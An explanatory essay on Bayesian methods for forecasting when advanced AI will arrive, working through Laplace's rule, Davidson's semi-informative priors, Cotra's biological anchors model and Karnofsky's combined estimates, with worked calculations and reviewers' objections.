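# Bayesian Reasoning About the Arrival and the Risk of Advanced AI

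## What it means to give advanced AI a probability

Bayesian reasoning treats a probability as a degree of belief, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that measures a person's confidence in a claim and changes with new evidence. Forecasters use it to estimate when advanced AI will arrive and, separately, how likely its arrival is to end in catastrophe. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early forecast of its arrival in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected the first such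 machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

Good was a leading Bayesian statistician. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces his approach to Alan Turing, under whom he worked on German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In the 1965 paper, Good insisted that a rational person should consider both prior probabilities and the weight of the evidence in every practical inference. He gave neither for his forecast about the machine. He listed it among conclusions he described as primarily his own opinions, and he put no figure on "more probable than not".

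The century ended and nobody had built the machine, so Good's forecast failed. But someone who gives events a 60% probability expects four in ten of them not to happen, so one miss does not show that the 60% was unreasonable at the time. How much the miss should count against Good depends on what sort of claim he was making.

### Frequencies, chances and beliefs

People use the word "probability" for at least three different things, and two of them fit the arrival of advanced AI badly.

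On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens. This works for dice and life insurance, but not for events that happen at most once. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin tossed only once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 however fair the coin is. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency reading, accepted this consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. The first arrival of advanced AI is also a single case. A forecaster can count it as one member of a larger group, such as ambitious technologies that scientists have tried to build, but people disagree about which group to choose.

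On the second reading, a probability is a physical chance, a tendency in the world that exists regardless of what anyone believes. A radium atom, for example, has a chance of about one half of decaying within 1,600 years. Some philosophers allow such chances for one-off events, so this reading does not rule out a probability for advanced AI. But that probability would be hard to estimate, because AI research has only one history and no equivalent of the law of decay, which physicists can test on a great many atoms. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects to single-case chances in general, arguing that nobody can test statements about them.

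A degree of belief requires only a person and a claim, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. AI forecasters generally use probability in this sense, and some say so explicitly. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Frequencies can still serve as evidence. Someone who knows only that one in fifty comparable projects succeeded has reason to start near 2%. Single cases are also hard to interpret outside AI. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviewed nine conceptions of probability to work out what a risk means for one individual, and still found the concept "subtle and elusive".

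The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability is about bets. Suppose a person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that advanced AI arrives by 2050, and also 0.6 that it does not, would pay £1.20 for the two bets. Exactly one of the bets would pay out, so they would lose 20p whatever happened. Credences that obey the rules of probability never expose their holder to a sure loss like this.

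Bets on catastrophe are awkward because nobody could enjoy the winnings if the world ended. The standard solution is to identify a person's credence with the price they regard as fair for the bet, whether or not they would ever place it.

Philosophers call obedience to these rules coherence. It is a weak requirement, since a forecaster can be coherent whether they give advanced AI a 2% or a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. Bayesians in the tradition of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti ask for little more than coherence and a rule for updating on evidence. Objective Bayesians also hold that the evidence largely settles what a rational person should believe. The difference matters a good deal for AI, where the evidence is thin enough that two careful people can start with very different probabilities.

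### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating probabilities. Its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, meaning one part in favour and four against.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are those they hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the full statement is:

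P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

where the vertical bar means "given". Take as the hypothesis that advanced AI arrives within twenty years, and suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. AI systems then improve quickly for several years. The forecaster judges that such a run had a 60% probability if arrival is within twenty years and a 10% probability if it is not, which makes the likelihood ratio 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 4. To turn them back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both: 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%.

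The evidence affects the credence only through this ratio. If the forecaster had thought fast progress 60% probable on either hypothesis, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 20%, however impressive the progress. So an argument that some AI result is evidence that arrival is closer has to include a claim about how surprising the result would have been if arrival were far off, and people tend to leave this out.

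The prior can also outweigh strong evidence. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), 0.5% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is about 50, much stronger than the 6 above, but the odds that someone who tests positive is ill are only about 1 to 4. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. According to an account in Gizmodo, Good raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1 late in life, so that new evidence could in principle change his mind.

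A forecaster with several pieces of evidence multiplies their likelihood ratios. Zabell describes how Turing took logarithms at Bletchley Park so that his staff could add instead. His unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the AI example, the prior odds come to about −6.0 decibans, the evidence adds 7.8, and the total of 1.8 corresponds to odds of 6 to 4. Adding is valid only when each item is new information given the others. Ten benchmark records that all reflect one underlying improvement in AI are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a forecaster who adds all ten will end up far too confident.

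### Probabilities over dates

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive needs a defined milestone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, regardless of how it scores on tests. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a higher bar than AGI. Forecasts vary a great deal depending on which definition is used.

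Once the milestone is fixed, the forecaster spreads probability over the years in which it might arrive. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 80% by the end of 2100, leaving 20% for later dates or never. AGI is then as likely as not to have arrived by the end of 2040, so 2040 is the median date. The median alone is a poor summary, because another forecaster could share it but put 30% before 2030, which would call for quite different plans. Some forecasts also have no median within the century. Davidson's central estimate, which deliberately leaves out most evidence about how AI is progressing, is 20% by 2100.

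The passing of time is also evidence. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster in the example must drop the 10% probability assigned to arrival by then and rescale the remaining 90%. The chance of arrival by 2040 falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, and the median moves past 2040. Bayes' theorem requires this shift when nothing else has changed, so a later median is not by itself a sign of bad forecasting.

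### Grading a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. Calibration is necessary, but forecasters can easily achieve it without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

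Scoring rules grade accuracy more fully. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good himself. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a person's true credence is q and they report p, they expect a penalty of

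q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the only part they control, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q. Exaggeration does not pay, and neither does false modesty.

Under these formulas, if Good meant 60% by "more probable than not", his failed prediction gets a Brier penalty of 0.36 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.92, using natural logarithms. If he meant 90%, the penalties are 0.81 and 2.30. A forecaster who answered 50% would have received 0.25 and 0.69, so Good did worse than a coin flip, though not much worse if he meant 60%. The two rules treat extreme confidence differently, since the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A related rule,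 the continuous ranked probability score, evaluates a whole distribution over dates by adding up the Brier penalties for "arrival by this date" across every possible date.

All of this requires many outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until AGI arrives or many predicted dates pass, forecasters of AGI have to be judged by their record on nearer and smaller questions.

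### The argument for early arrival

Arrival and catastrophe need separate probabilities. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The probability that advanced AI causes one is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given arrival. Someone who gives arrival 60%, and catastrophe given arrival 5%, must give catastrophe from advanced AI 3% overall. Good judged the two separately. He thought arrival more likely than not, but wrote of the value of such a machine to the world that "the sign is uncertain". He also opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early.

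The Bayesian case about arrival, in its barest form, runs as follows:

1. The prior probability that advanced AI arrives within a foreseeable period is not negligible.
2. The evidence, mainly the progress of AI systems, is more probable if arrival is near than if it is distant.
3. Updating on that evidence brings the posterior above one half.
4. Preparation for arrival is therefore warranted.

Davidson puts the prior probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The table shows the posterior probabilities that result from several priors, using the likelihood ratio of 6 from the earlier example only as an illustration.

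| Prior | Posterior after a likelihood ratio of 6 | Likelihood ratio at which the posterior reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 99 |
| 8% | 34% | 11.5 |
| 18% | 57% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 4 |

A non-negligible prior and favourable evidence are not enough to make early arrival more likely than not. Someone who starts at 8% needs evidence more than eleven times as probable if advanced AI arrives early as if it doesn't, and has to defend that ratio. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and they take this agreement as strengthening the evidence. The agreement probably adds less than the number of methods suggests, since all of them respond to the same advances in AI.

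The case for preparing needs a premise about costs. A posterior above one half makes that case easier to state, but a much lower one could still support it. If preparing costs one unit and would avert a loss of twenty, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack on the scale of 9/11 even if they think it unlikely.

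Three groups object to the argument. People who defend low probabilities think the prior is smaller or the evidence weaker than the argument assumes, so the posterior stays well below one half. People who regard the exercise as speculation reject any prior, because they see no sound basis for assigning one to an unprecedented event. People who prefer ranges accept the updating but not the single prior. In their view, someone who can't narrow the prior beyond 1% to 18% should end up with a range of 6% to 57% in the example above, and should decline to say whether arrival by 2036 is more likely than not.

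## Estimating arrival from seventy years of failed attempts

AI became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. By the end of 2020, researchers had worked on it for 64 years without success. Davidson made the most explicit attempt to turn that record into a probability. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only what resources were going into AI research and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

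The answer is only a starting point, because this person knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than paying a human to do the same work. He chose 2036 because in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI arriving within twenty years at more than 10%. Karnofsky later used Davidson's estimate in his own argument for taking AI seriously.

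### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and started from a uniform prior, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Applying this to AGI means treating each calendar year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails.

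For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, n + 1 failures in a row have probability 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the probability of n failures in a row, gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run of failures.

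With 64 failures, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year, or about 1.5%. For the sixteen years to the end of 2036, multiply the chances of failure in each year:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

The weakness of this calculation is its starting point, since the rule gives 1/2 before any failures, when n is 0. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, points out that people at the Dartmouth workshop who followed the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects should have rejected those odds. The prior leaves out what was already known about such projects, so only the failures since 1956 lower the estimate, and the 20% is still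 inflated by the high starting point.

The early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts, though the choice of time unit shouldn't change someone's expectations about AI. If a trial is two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it is a month, the chance rises to 99%.

### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the starting point vary. The uniform prior has the same effect as two imaginary trials before the real ones, one a success and the other a failure. Davidson replaces these with two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first real trial succeeds, and it equals the fraction of imaginary trials that were successes. The number of imaginary successes, v, which he calls virtual successes, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate. There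 are then v/f imaginary trials, and after n real failures the next trial succeeds with probability

v / (v/f + n)

Mathematically, f and v define a beta distribution over p, and Laplace's uniform prior is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. When v is 1, multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson's preferred value of f is 1/300. With 64 failures and 16 years remaining, the probability of arrival by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or about 4%.

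The value of v matters much less. Suppose someone starts with a yearly probability of 1/100 and then sees fifty years of failure. With v = 0.1, their probability falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction, since fifty failures are not surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/105, which he thinks is too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When f is 1/300, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

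Reasonable changes to the start date have a similarly small effect. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, gives about 5%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.2% if a year of ancient history counts as much as a year of modern research. The estimate rises to about 3% when Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress.

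So almost everything depends on f. Davidson bases his value on four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so his cautious reading is a 25% chance within the first hundred years, which corresponds to an f of 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within fifty years, gives 1/50.
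- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If there are ten of these, a high f for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. This suggests an upper limit of about 1/100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counts two in all of history, which puts f below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About one open conjecture in 170 is solved per year. The data here are the best of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

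He describes all of these arguments as fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for f is 1/1000 to 1/100.

### The same calculation at the end of 2026

Almost six years have passed since Davidson's cut-off. If AGI in his sense does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failures and ten years left. Laplace's rule then gives 10/(2 + 70 + 9) = 10/81, or about 12%. Setting f to 1/300 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. The table gives results for other values of f, always with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

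| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2026 | AGI within 16 years, as seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having six fewer years left, rather than from the six additional failures. For windows of equal length, the estimate hardly changes, as the last column shows. The chance of success in the next year drops only from 1/364 to 1/370.

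Six failures are weak evidence because almost everyone expected them. Six failures in a row have a probability of 98.0% if AGI has a 1/300 chance of arriving each year and 99.4% if the chance is 1/1000, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the more pessimistic hypothesis is only 1.01. Failure is more informative for people who started out very optimistic. Laplace's rule, for example, starts with a 1/2 chance and falls to 1/72 after seventy years of failure.

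This is a problem for anyone who argues that AGI must be far off because people have been trying and failing for decades. To get a probability below 1% for 2036 from the calendar-year rule now, a forecaster needs an f below about 1/920, which means having expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries. The probability is then low because of that expectation, and the seventy years of failure lower it only slightly.

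### Counting research and computing power instead of years

Calendar time is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also tries a version in which each trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, the field's rapid growth would put most of the probability of AGI within a period of about twenty years, and he sees no basis for being that specific.

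To carry over the value of f, he supposes that 1/300 per year would be right for a field whose research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the American average from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers has grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40:

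40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

Fast growth roughly doubles the estimate, even though it adds past failures as well as future attempts. With a low f, the extra failures barely reduce the chance of success per trial, so the extra attempts raise the estimate almost in proportion to their number. At the end of 2026, with the same growth rate, the estimate would be about 5%.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million, the cost of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Together, these assumptions imply an increase in computation of between about two thousand and two million times.

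He then had to decide how many doublings of computation were equivalent to one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending figure and 13% with the higher one. His central estimate for this version is 15%, because he also gives weight to models of how much computation AGI would require.

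### Combining the rules

Each choice of trial, start date, f and v produces a different rule, and Davidson is not certain of any of them. He gives each rule a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as AGI fails to arrive. Statisticians call such a set of weights a hyperprior, since it is a prior over priors.

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If the 1/10 figure were right, 64 years of failure would be quite surprising, so by 2020 its weight has fallen from a third to 7%. The weight on 1/1000 has risen to 56%. The combined probability of arrival by 2036 is 5.4%, but it would have been 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

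Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. In his example, a person thinks a button is equally likely to make a sound on half of all presses or to never make one. If the person never revises that view, they give each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so give three presses a 58% chance of producing at least one. But they also think there is a 50% chance that the button can't make a sound. These two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 108%.

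He also assigns some probability to AGI being impossible. Continued failure raises this probability slowly. Someone who starts at 20%, and otherwise uses the calendar-year rule with f = 1/300, reaches only 23% by 2020.

The table shows the inputs and results for his low, central and high estimates.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
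| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

According to Epoch AI, the central estimate gives a 10% probability of AGI by about 2044 and a median arrival date after 2100. Davidson also calculated that if AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central estimate of the probability that it arrives by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Another year without AGI lowers it slightly further.

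### What the reviewers said

Three academic reviews accompanied the report. In one, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern considered it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. He thought its central figure was as reasonable as any other single number, but he would not have bet money on it. He suspected that ten clever people could easily think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research, or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough.

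Halpern objected mainly to using a single probability at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get 50% for heads, although a person knows much more about the first. He would have kept a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and used them to choose the action with the smallest weighted regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

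In reply, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety research has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Suppose four of five equally weighted distributions put AGI far away. The expected payoff from investing is then 3/5, below the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. Someone who wants to minimise their worst regret does invest, because their largest possible regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't. Davidson agreed that the choice of decision rule matters, but said he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. He also accepted that the results were only one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

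The philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report with Jeremy Strasser, objected to its final figure of 7.3%. They thought the decimal place hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the answer, and that a wider range would be more appropriate. They also suggested that the evidence may not justify any precise probability, which is different from saying that it permits several. The published report rounds to 8%, and Davidson says he attaches no meaning to more than one significant figure. He later noted that the reviewers had criticised the precision of his estimate without saying it was too high or too low. That is true, but rounding doesn't answer their stronger objection. His range of 1% to 18% doesn't answer it either, because it comes from varying the inputs, and each set of inputs still produces one exact probability.

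In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, he also defended treating AI research as a series of identical trials, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and progress comes in stages. To test how much this assumption matters, he modelled AGI as a collection of separate problems that researchers must all solve, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the earliest decades to later ones.

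This result depends on not knowing how many problems remain. If someone is sure that three independent problems remain unsolved after 64 years, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and all three a 0.8% chance. Davidson considers the independence assumption unrealistic, since it would mean that solving 997 earlier problems gives no evidence about how hard the last three are.

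In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) complained that some mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them. He also worried that the framework leaves out too much. The model's probability is highest at the start and declines from there, so if the true distribution peaks in some later period, the model will be least reliable for the earliest dates. He would have trusted it more for a median date than for the report's main result, the small probabilities over the next few years.

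Davidson's general defence is that any reasonable alternative would change the answer by less than a factor of two if the chance of success in the first hundred years stayed the same. But he rules out in advance any distribution that singles out a particular period, because his isolated observer would have no reason to choose one, though someone with evidence about AI itself might.

### How much the estimate can support

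The choice of f affects the result more than anything else, and the historical record provides little evidence for choosing it. Changing f from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the calendar-year estimate by six, but seventy years of failure are only about 1.2 times as probable if the yearly chance of AGI is 1/1000 as if it is 1/300. Better data on how long other ambitious projects took would help, but forecasters would still have to decide which projects resemble AGI. The reviewers suggested very different ones, including immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply, and human flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson was unsure what values of f these would imply.

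He acknowledges that he set the weights on the different rules by intuition. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, to see whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated. The report lists this test as future work, so it offers no track record for the method.

None of his three sets of inputs brings the probability of AGI to one half this century. In 1956, the calendar-year rule with f at 1/300 would have put the median arrival date 299 years ahead, in 2255. After seventy years of failure, the median is 369 years away, in 2395.

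The method supports the first premise of the Bayesian argument for early arrival, that the prior probability is not negligible. It can't support the rest of the argument, because its central estimate for 2036 would have fallen from 8% to below 5% by now whether AI had stagnated since 2020 or improved enormously. At the lower estimate, evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 21, instead of 11.5, to raise the probability to one half.

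## Estimating arrival from the computing power required

Davidson's prior leaves out most of what people know about AI systems and the cost of building them. His colleague at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, had already tried a more direct method, now called the biological anchors model, in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and then when a developer could afford that much.

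In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra defined AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in 2.5 years instead of 25. She used the date when training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date of arrival. Transformative AI could arrive sooner if many specialised systems together had the same effect, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable training data.

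### From brains to training requirements

From the 1990s, well before Cotra's work, forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing speed and asked when a computer that fast would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates for AGI fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the large amount of computation needed to find the program for a mind that such a computer could run. In current AI, developers find the program by training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, over an enormous number of examples.

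Cotra started from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate assumes that each synapse fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations. Neurons may do complicated work internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this work would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain. The model might need less because it could be less capable than a person in some ways, but human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are compared with eyes.

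The amount of training such a model needs is harder to estimate. Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022).

| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, with up to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10³² | 15% |
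| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model, with 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

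The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for managing a long project. The computation needed for training is the model's operations per second of experience, multiplied by the horizon and by the number of data points. For the medium horizon, central values of 10¹⁶ operations per second, 3 × 10⁴ seconds and about 2 × 10¹³ data points give roughly 10³⁴ operations. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

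The lifetime anchor needed the most adjustment. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs only about 10²⁴ in 32 years, and OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3. Without adjustment, the anchor implied a good chance that the largest systems of 2020 were already transformative. They weren't, so Cotra raised the median by a factor of 10,000 and gave the anchor little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as fast as a nematode worm.

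Her combined distribution for the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### When developers could afford it

All these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra made three further forecasts:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
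- **Hardware.** The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- **Spending.** The budget of the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The probability of arrival by a given year is then

P(arrival by year Y) ≈ w₁F₁(Y) + w₂F₂(Y) + … + w₆F₆(Y)

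where each w is an anchor's weight and each F(Y) is the chance that its requirement is affordable by year Y.

A rough calculation for 2050 combines these estimates. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. Twelve halvings of the price would raise that to about 4 × 10²⁰ by 2050, and twelve halvings of the requirement would make each operation as useful as about 4,000 in 2020. A $100 billion training run would then be equivalent to about 1.7 × 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the medians of four anchors, which together have 60% of the weight. Each anchor is a wide distribution, though, and Cotra's full calculation gave a figure lower than 60%.

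Her estimated probability of arrival was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by later dates, because by then researchers would have found methods other than scaling up those of 2020.

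### Karnofsky's summary

A year later, in *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky made the clearest claim that transformative AI is more likely than not. He combined the sources in this table and put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cotra's model | over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
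| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky** | **over 10%** | **50%** | **two thirds** |

Karnofsky used Davidson's study, along with studies of economic history and past AI forecasts, to judge how strong the direct evidence needed to be. One long-run projection pointed to explosive economic growth between 2043 and 2065. A review of earlier predictions found that excitement about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers had often exaggerated that excitement.

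*Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than its own but "not much lower". That is true for 2036, where moving from Davidson's 8% to the paper's 10% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. But moving from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes a ratio of 6.7, and moving from 20% to two thirds for 2100 takes a ratio of 8. Most of the evidence for these larger shifts has to come from Cotra's model and one survey. Some of it is also counted twice, since Davidson's central estimate already gives weight to models of the computation AGI would require.

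*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside exercise, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cited. But Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, had produced many of those reports, so the finding is mainly a check on how he combined them.

### Where to move the probability

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, but he thought she had put too much probability on very large computing requirements. In 2021 he asked readers to imagine that AI developers suddenly had 10¹² times as much computation, and he described what they might build with it. Anyone who is sure this would be enough must take probability away from every larger requirement. Kokotajlo and his critics disagreed about how to redistribute that probability.

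Kokotajlo wanted to spread the probability that had been above the limit over all the smaller requirements, in proportion to the probability they already had. He compared the problem to guessing how much steel a new bridge needs. Someone whose guesses run from 10² to 10⁹ tons, and who then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, should become more confident in all the amounts below that, not just those close to it. A critic replied that showing how to make something for 10¹² dollars gives no reason to think anyone can make it for 10⁶. On that view, the probability should be concentrated just below the limit.

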